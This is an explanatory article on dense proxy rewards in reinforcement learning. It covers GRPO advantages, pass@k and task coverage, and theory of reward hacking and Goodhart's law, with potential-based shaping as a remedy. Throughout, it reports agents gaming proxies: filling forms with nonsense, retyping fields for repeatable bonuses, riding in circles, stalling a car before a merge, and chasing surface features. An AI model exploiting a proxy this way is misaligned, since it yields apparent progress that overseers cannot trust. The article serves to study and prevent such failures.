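# Dense Proxy Rewards in Learned Agents: Apparent Improvement and Lost Task Discovery

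## What are dense rewards, proxies and task discovery?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical scores, called rewards, for what it did, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Designers often want something that an untrained agent almost never achieves, such as a repaired piece of software or a completed booking, so they add frequent smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead there. These are called dense rewards, and they are proxies because they stand in for what the designers want. An agent can get steadily better at earning a proxy reward while the number of tasks it can complete stays flat or falls.

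### One web form, two kinds of reward

Suppose an agent has to book a flight on a web page by typing a departure city, a destination, a date and a number of passengers into four fields and then pressing Submit. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained agents on tasks like this, including an airline's booking page. In the standard vocabulary, which they use, the agent observes a *state* at each step (here the instruction and the current page) and chooses an *action* (clicking on an element or typing a string). Its *policy*, written π(a|s), is the probability it assigns to each action a in a state s. One run from the opening page to the end is an *episode*; attempt, rollout and trajectory mean nearly the same thing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: R = Σₜ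 γᵗ rₜ₊₁, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

The designers want this agent to make a correct booking, which is the true objective. The most direct reward is a sparse one, which gives 1 for a correct booking at the end of the episode and 0 for anything else. Liu and colleagues used a version with +1 and −1 and switched off all partial rewards in their experiments.

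Dense rewards come in two forms, and the literature uses one word for both. Some arrive at many steps. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on synthetic websites for training agents, turns each task into a list of yes-or-no conditions: the agent has visited the required page, the form's constraints hold, the new record exists in the site's database with the right attributes. The weighted share of conditions that hold is a progress score Ψ between 0 and 1, and the reward for a step is

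1 if the task is now complete + α × (Ψ after the step − Ψ before it) − a penalty for a rejected action − a small cost per step,

where α sets the weight of progress. An agent that enters the date correctly earns something straight away, and loses it again if it deletes the date.

Other dense rewards are given only once, at the end, but allow partial credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both a sparse and a dense reward for an agent whose work is checked by M automatic tests. The sparse reward is 1 if all M tests pass and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward is the number of passing tests divided by M. With one test per field, a booking with three of four fields correct scores 0 on the sparse reward and 0.75 on the dense one.

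In both forms, the agent trains on a proxy reward, a signal used in place of the true objective. A sparse reward can also be a proxy if the final check is incomplete. For example, a test that checks only for a confirmation page will pass a booking for the wrong day.

### Why designers add dense rewards

Suppose an untrained agent picks the right action one time in ten at each of the five steps of the booking, and any mistake spoils the result. It will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. Under the sparse reward, all the other attempts score the same, whether the agent filled in four fields correctly or pressed Submit on an empty form. Under the dense reward, the agent earns a reward at the first step in one attempt out of ten. Premature submission also happens in practice. Liu and colleagues trained an agent on a task with five to twelve boxes to tick, first to imitate demonstrations and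 then on the sparse reward. It tended to press Submit before it had ticked them all, and its success rate was 0%.

How much a sparse reward helps depends on how often the agent already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training video-generating models on a sparse success reward for 1,000 steps. Success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle.

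When agents work for hours, a pass-or-fail reward gives little information for the computing time used. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model to operate a Linux terminal on tasks that could take 300 or more commands. One batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computer time, and a pass-or-fail reward returned a single bit for each attempt. Their first run with that reward raised the model's score from 43.8% to 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks, still below the 49.4% reached by supervised training. A later run rewarded the number of passing tests, divided by 20, and reached 64.0%. The dense reward can't be credited with the whole difference, because the later run also started from the supervised model, used other tasks and had a better-prepared training set-up. Yang and colleagues write of their results on a related benchmark that the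 comparison does not isolate the reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Much recent work trains language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the final answer of each attempt, and the result is the reward. Training then makes the attempts that passed more likely.

A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and judges the attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts with one another. For each task it samples a group of G attempts, collects their rewards r₁, …, r_G, and computes an *advantage* for each:

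Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38.

If all eight attempts fail (an all-fail group), every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The outcome reward then gives no gradient, that is, no direction in which to change the policy. A group where every attempt succeeds also gives no gradient. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ. For a hard task with p = 0.05, Pu and colleagues put this probability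 at 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32.

Designers can work around the problem without changing the reward by discarding groups with identical rewards, scheduling tasks by difficulty, or starting some attempts from part of an expert's solution. *Tev* (2026) lists these methods and objects that they all need enough solvable tasks to fill a batch. A dense reward does not have this requirement, because it gives different scores to failed attempts that got different distances. However, it carries another risk. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed that when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify a very small bonus.

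### Correlating with success and producing it

Designers usually have evidence only that a reward correlates with success, which does not mean that the policy that maximises the reward will succeed.

Suppose the booking agent earns a bonus for leaving no field empty. In 100 early attempts, it fills every field 20 times, and 10 of those bookings are correct. The 80 forms with gaps all fail. The correlation between bonus and success is 0.67, but this describes only attempts the agent made before it trained on the bonus. Training produces a different policy, which makes different attempts. For example, a policy that types the same city into all four fields and presses Submit collects the bonus every time and never books a flight. A proxy gain is a rise in the proxy reward without a matching rise in the true objective.

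In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two claims. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and added a dense reward for each part of a solution that raised the estimated chance of a correct answer. At regular checkpoints they measured whether the reward's update pointed the same way as an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. With a heavy weight on the dense reward, the two directions stayed almost identical (a cosine of 0.969 to 1.000, where 1 means the same direction) while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. With light weights, accuracy was equivalent to that of ordinary GRPO within three points. So a reward can pass a strict test of agreement with the true objective throughout training and still go with a worse policy at the end.

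A proxy can also diverge from the objective without doing harm. In the main run of Yang and colleagues, the average training reward levelled off after about 50 steps, yet the score on the held-out benchmark (tasks kept out of training) rose from 55–57% to a peak of 64.0%. They attribute this to the model changing which tests it passed without passing many more. The average reward also doesn't show how many tasks were solved, because an unfinished attempt at a hard task that passes 10 of 20 tests scores 0.5, while a complete solution to an easy task with four tests scores 0.2.

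### Task discovery, task coverage and pass@k

Even the true success rate, averaged over tasks, does not show which tasks the agent can solve at all. Task discovery is an agent's first success on a task it could not solve before. Task coverage is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts, k.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use "coverage" in this sense, and their results show why k has to stay fixed. One model solved 15.9% of the software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt at each, and 56% within 250 attempts. With unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible output some probability would reach 100%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses an average success rate after k attempts, since "coverage" suggests that a problem is either solved or not.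 The objection is fair, because "could not solve before" always means within some number of attempts. A task on which the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts will be solved less than 1% of the time at k = 8 and about 63% of the time at k = 1,000.

The word "coverage" has other uses that can cause confusion. Liu and colleagues describe demonstrations that cover a small part of the state space, meaning the situations an agent might meet. Pu and colleagues use "signal coverage" for the chance that a GRPO group contains both successes and failures and so provides a gradient. An agent that solved every task on every attempt would have 100% task coverage but zero signal coverage.

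The usual measure of task coverage is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over tasks; pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, comes out too low on average. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimator gives 50% and the shortcut 41%.

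Average success and coverage can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A solves each of four web forms 90% of the time and never solves another six, while agent B solves each of the ten 30% of the time. Agent A has the higher average success, 36% versus 30%, but agent B covers all ten forms and agent A covers only four.

| Attempts per task (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
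| 1 | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 51% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 94.2% |

A has the higher average success rate and would rank above B on most leaderboards. But B has solved more tasks than A by the second attempt, and within eight attempts it solves more than nine tasks while A solves four. If training had turned B into A, average success would have risen by six points.

Which agent is better depends on whether there is a way to tell correct attempts from wrong ones. A user who gets one attempt and no checker is better off with agent A. Brown and colleagues found that the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by voting or by a learned scoring model, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Agent A's advantage may not hold for software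 with good tests, because the tests can identify the correct attempt.

The trade-off appears even without further training. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Trained agents can show a milder form of the reversal. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on a reward for predicting what it would observe next and another on coin flips, then tested both on simulated household tasks. The prediction-trained agent had the higher pass@1 (37.3% against 30.4%) but the lower pass@64 (83.9% against 87.2%). The gap at 64 attempts is small, and both agents did much better than the untrained model, which scored 11.5% on pass@1 and 56.2% on pass@64.

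B is in a much stronger position during training, when a checker is always available. With groups of eight and a sparse reward, about 94% of B's groups on each of the ten tasks contain both successes and failures. In A's groups on its six unsolved tasks, every attempt fails, so A can learn about those tasks from the outcome reward only through what carries over from the other four.

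## Why does training on a correlated reward break the correlation?

The booking agent's bonus for leaving no field empty correlated with success only before the agent trained on it. Training changes how often the agent makes different kinds of attempt, so the correlation can change even though both rewards stay the same.

### A correlation belongs to a policy

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible answers to a prompt, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The generator produces the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2%. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature on which the third answer scores very high, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the generator's ordinary output, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88, because almost all of that output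 is one of the first two answers. But the third answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the best possible policy for a designer who wants high reward but penalises distance from the original generator, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Applied to the paper's numbers, it gives:

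| λ | Share of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | +0.88 |
| 20 | 89%, 5%, 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | +0.35 |
| 100 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 300 | 6%, 0%, 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 | −1.00 |

At first, training replaces the mediocre second answer with the good first one. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, reward can rise further only if the worst answer replaces the best. For this kind of training, average quality changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and quality under the current probabilities. Average quality therefore peaks (at 0.862, near λ = 29) when that covariance reaches zero, while average reward keeps rising. A correlation measured before training gives only the initial slope of average quality.

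*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a correlated proxy. A proxy is r-correlated with respect to a base policy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. By this definition, hacking has occurred in the table at λ = 300 but not at λ = 100, where quality is well past its peak yet still above its starting value of 0.743.

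### Unhackable proxies

A designer might hope for a proxy on which training can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would take. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In other words, the set of policies under consideration contains no pair π and π′ with

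J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Because the definition allows ties, a constant reward meets it, but the agent learns nothing from such a reward. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does also meets the definition, but a designer who had one would not need a substitute for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy meets the definition.

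Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward. Ignoring differences in value is also safe in some cases and not in others. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is unsafe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom gets twice the proxy reward of cleaning the kitchen but has a true value of only 2.5.

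Even the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns 0.5 on both, so its proxy return rises while its true return falls.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it, then any two rewards that are unhackable and not constant over the set rank its policies identically. This follows because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour within the open set raises one and lowers the other. The theorem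 also applies to the set of policies that already score near the maximum on the proxy, because that set contains an open set too.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This excludes the case of only two policies, where a proxy can only rank them the same way as the true reward, the opposite way, or equal. The result is of little help to a designer using reinforcement learning, because training usually adjusts an agent's action probabilities in small steps rather than choosing from a finite list of policies.

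Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either one. They are not worried about complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict, since it covers only proxies that initially correlate with the true reward and counts only a fall below the base policy. A proxy that is hackable in the strict sense can cause harm, but whether it does depends on the path that training takes.

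### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the law a specific form, in which the true return first rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy harder.

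They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, again with later steps discounted. Every policy is then a point in space, and all the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces, a polytope. The faces are limits on behaviour, since an agent cannot take an action less often than never. A reward is an arrow in the same space, and the expected return grows at a constant rate in the direction of the arrow. The distance between proxy and true reward is the angle between their arrows, after removing any part that makes no difference to how policies compare. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies alike. (Potential-based shaping, a dense reward equal to the discounted change in a fixed function of the state, leaves the angle as it was.)

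If training starts inside the polytope and always takes the steepest route up the proxy, it first moves in the direction of the proxy's reward vector. The true return also rises during this stage if the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face in the direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return.

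For example, suppose both arrows have length 1. The proxy's arrow points 30° to one side of the perpendicular to the face, and the true reward's arrow points 20° to the other side, so they are 50° apart. Inside the polytope, each unit of movement along the proxy's arrow raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by cos 50° = 0.64. Along the face, each unit still raises the proxy return by sin 30° = 0.5, but lowers the true return by sin 20° = 0.34. If the arrows were only 20° apart, the true reward's arrow would be on the proxy's side of the perpendicular, and the true return would keep rising, though more slowly.

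So the true return falls only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular. A path usually meets many faces, and the angle to the perpendicular shrinks along the way, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

The booking agent could reach such a face if its reward combined the bonus for filled fields with a small penalty per step. Early in training, it fills more fields, which raises both the proxy return and the number of correct bookings. Once it fills every field, it can raise the proxy return only by taking fewer steps, and typing the same city into every field takes fewer steps than looking up the right answers.

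To measure the effect, Karwowski and colleagues rescale both returns to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The *normalised drop height* is the gap between the highest true return during training and the true return at the end. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the drop occurs with proxies that people design for a task. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who had found the same rise and fall in language models trained against a learned reward.

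More distant proxies led to larger drops and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no clear difference. Rewards with more non-zero entries were associated with slightly larger drops, but this explained only about 1% of the variation, so it is weak evidence against dense rewards.

### Stopping early

If the geometry is right, a designer can avoid the drop by stopping at the right face. The proxy's own training curve contains a useful signal, because the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour shrinks at each turn (from 1 to 0.5 in the example above). Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

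(J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖,

where η is the occupancy measure and ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow. Up to that point, the true return cannot have fallen for any true reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit shrinks throughout training, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst case over all those possible true rewards.

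With θ = 50°, the threshold in the example is 0.77, so training stops at the face and avoids the fall. But the rule would also stop training there if the true reward were 50° from the proxy on the other side, because the proxy's curve would be the same. In that case, the true return would have risen by sin 80° = 0.98 for every further unit along the face.

In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every drop but lost true reward in most environments, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random transition tables to about 44% in a grid with a cliff. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the drop can be as large as with no rule at all. Estimating θ directly requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgement, and estimating occupancy measures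 from sampled episodes can be slow and noisy.

### When a means becomes an end

Two rewards can be almost parallel and still have very different best policies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an environment of three states:

- In the *common state* the agent earns 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal.
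- In the *instrumental goal* it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- In the *terminal goal* it earns a large reward M, and then always returns to the common state.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97 per step.

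Now suppose the designers want to encourage progress and raise the proxy reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to M/20 = 5. The agent that always moves on earns an average proxy reward of 1.03, while an agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there earns 5. Staying is therefore the best policy under the proxy, but its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible in this environment.

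The two rewards differ in only one state. For the agent that always moves on, their correlation is 0.998, and as vectors they are about 3° apart. Staying in the instrumental goal is optimal whenever the proxy reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which here is 0.99, or about 1% of the reward in the terminal goal. The outcome also depends on how long the agent takes to get back. A proxy reward of M/20 makes staying optimal only if ε is below 1/19. With ε = 0.1, the agent that moves on earns 8.75 per step on the proxy, so staying is no longer optimal.

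The theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers a wider class of proxies. Let the value V*(s) of a state be the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that the best policy collects after starting there. The instrumental goal has a low reward but nearly the same value as the terminal goal, which is one step away. A proxy *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

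(1 − β) × reward + β × value, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

Suppose that the proxy conflates reward and value to at least a fixed degree β* > 0, whatever the values of M and ε. Then, however small β* is, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3, but weaker conditions are enough. For example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a degree of 0.03 is sufficient.

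The theorem applies only to this three-state environment, and it assumes that the task never ends and that the agent optimizes the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit states with high reward but can easily stay in states with high value and little reward. They leave a general theorem to future work. In one of their real cases, which fits this pattern well, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge on a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

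### Nine proxies in four simulations

Before most of this theory appeared, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) looked for the same kind of harm in larger simulations. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for four environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguish three kinds of fault. A *misweighting* gives the right considerations the wrong weights. An *ontological* fault uses different quantities to capture the same idea. A *scope* fault measures the right quantity over too small an area or period.

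For each proxy, they trained agents with neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
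| Traffic | uses average speed in place of commuting time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | penalises health costs too little | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID-19 | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
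| Insulin | uses health risk in place of the cost to the patient | ontological | yes | no |

In four of the five harmful cases, the loss came abruptly as the networks grew. The clearest example is a self-driving car joining a motorway, where the reward was average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it joined. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake, but the average commute got longer because one car was stuck. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

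Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were bad ones. For a given network size, they measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once in the first 1% of training and once when proxy reward was highest. Only the motorway task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation. In the others, the correlation fell after training but was still high, and some of them showed harm anyway. Correlation was of some use as a guide, since the most highly correlated pairs showed no harm and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. But the three-state example has a correlation of 0.998, so no threshold below 1 can be safe in every environment.

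The rate of five out of nine doesn't carry over to other rewards, because Pan and colleagues made the proxies faulty on purpose. The count also depends on which kind of capability they varied. They list the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement as harmless, but when they varied training length instead of network size, the true reward rose and then fell.

### Proxy gains without a fall

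In some later experiments, the true reward never rises, so there is no later decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward and the rolling correlation between the two stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. A rule that stops training when the true reward drops would not have ended this run.

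*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates whether the true reward stays flat or falls to the errors in the proxy. Strong optimisation concentrates on cases where the proxy is very high, including cases where only the error is high. Further optimisation brings no benefit if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal, and it does harm if they are more common still.

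Averaging can also hide a loss. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that learns to imitate people. The model can improve its average score by predicting cars' positions slightly better on wide roads while responding worse to hazards, which are rare and barely affect the average. The paper proposes splitting the objective into many separate requirements, each with a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't count, and testing the model on requirements it did not train on. The guarantees cover only requirements from the same family, so the designer still has to choose a family that captures what matters.

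Theory supports limiting optimisation but does not specify where the limit should be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With any smaller, nonzero amount of information, some proxy and some limit on capability still let the agent improve on existing performance. Instead of stopping optimisation, *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising the agent for moving away from its base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on that method, explains that the penalised objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the agent must stay closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker.

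At least one result does not fit the geometric explanation. On a path through the polytope, the true return falls only after training turns in a direction that opposes the true reward. But when Singh and colleagues gave their dense reward a heavy weight, accuracy halved even though their measurements showed no such turn.

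## Which dense rewards can an agent exploit?

The easiest dense reward to exploit is one that an agent can collect more than once for the same progress. Suppose the booking form has ten fields, and the agent earns 0.1 each time it fills a field and 1 for submitting the form correctly. It would earn 2 by filling each field correctly once and submitting the form, but it could earn 5 by retyping the same field 50 times without making a booking.

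### Repeatable rewards

Making the bonus smaller may not stop the agent from exploiting it. Once the form is complete, the agent can submit it for a reward of 1 or keep retyping a field for 0.1 per step. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, retyping forever gives a return of 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.9, and at the common setting of 0.99 it is 10. In general, collecting a bonus c at every step gives a higher return than taking a final reward R if c > (1 − γ)R, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus just over 1% of the final reward is enough. If there is a deadline and the agent can observe how much time is left, it does best by retyping until the last step and then submitting.

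In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Each lap of a circle 10 metres across includes 10 metres of rewarded progress. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, 100 laps earn as much as getting there, and the agent can keep circling. If the penalty for riding away equalled the reward for riding towards the goal, a lap would earn no net reward.

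### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule and traced several well-known failures of dense rewards to breaking it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this is safe takes one line. In an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total of the added rewards is

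Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (In an endless episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.) The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant. The ranking of policies is therefore the same under the shaped reward as under the original.

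*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, is safe in every environment. If the added rewards had the same discounted total on every route from any given state to the end, the designer could call that total −Φ(s), and the added reward would have the form above. So an added reward without this form must have different totals on two routes from some state. It changes the best policy whenever the true reward favours the route with the smaller total by less than the difference between the totals.

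In the form example, the potential is 0.1 times the number of filled fields, with no discounting. The agent earns 0.1 for filling an empty field, gets nothing for retyping a filled one, and loses 0.1 for clearing one. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, so the agent loses whatever it has collected for filling fields. The totals below include the reward of 1 for a correct booking.

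| Behaviour | True reward | 0.1 for every fill | 0.1 for the first fill of each field | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills ten fields correctly and submits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Types the same city into all ten and submits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retypes one field 50 times until time runs out | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Taking the bonus back at the end keeps the agent from gaining by filling the form with nonsense, even though the agent then gets 1 − 1 = 0 for the step that completes the booking. Without this deduction, the designer is left with the first-fill bonus, which stops the retyping but still rewards nonsense. Under the first-fill bonus, a careful policy that books correctly 30% of the time and otherwise runs out of time after three fields earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.81 on average, less than the 1 the agent gets for typing the same city everywhere.

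The cancellation also requires the potential to depend only on the state, so the theorem doesn't cover a bonus for choosing a particular action. The potential must stay fixed as well, or at least the number subtracted on leaving a state must equal the number added on arriving there. If the potential comes from a learned model, updating that model in the middle of an episode breaks this condition.

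The discount factor in F must also match the one in the agent's return. The progress reward in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* is the progress score after a step minus the score before it, with no γ. If an agent with γ = 0.99 fills a field that adds 0.1 to the score and clears it on the next step, it gains 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001. Repeating this forever yields only about 0.05 in total. A penalty slightly above 0.0005 per step removes that gain, so the small step penalty in that reward is probably enough.

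With potential-based shaping, the designer doesn't have to tune the size of the bonus to keep the best policy, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling but sped up learning only marginally.

### A safe optimum that the agent never finds

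The theorem compares policies, and an agent in training has to find the good ones first. For some learners it is possible to work out exactly what the shaping does. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After each step it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Given the same experience, a learner that receives the shaped reward and starts with a table of zeros makes the same updates as one that receives only the original reward and starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. Their tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), so they rank the actions in each state identically. Potential-based shaping thus acts as an initial guess at each state's value, and the agent corrects a bad guess only in the states it visits.

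When shaping bonuses cancel over an episode, GRPO may get no benefit from them. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping changes every attempt's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The advantages don't change, and a group in which every attempt fails still gives no gradient. To learn from such a group, the designer has to credit individual steps or let the agent keep its bonus at the end, but keeping the bonus gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Telescoping also doesn't ensure stable training, since a bounded reward that telescopes has still caused a collapse.

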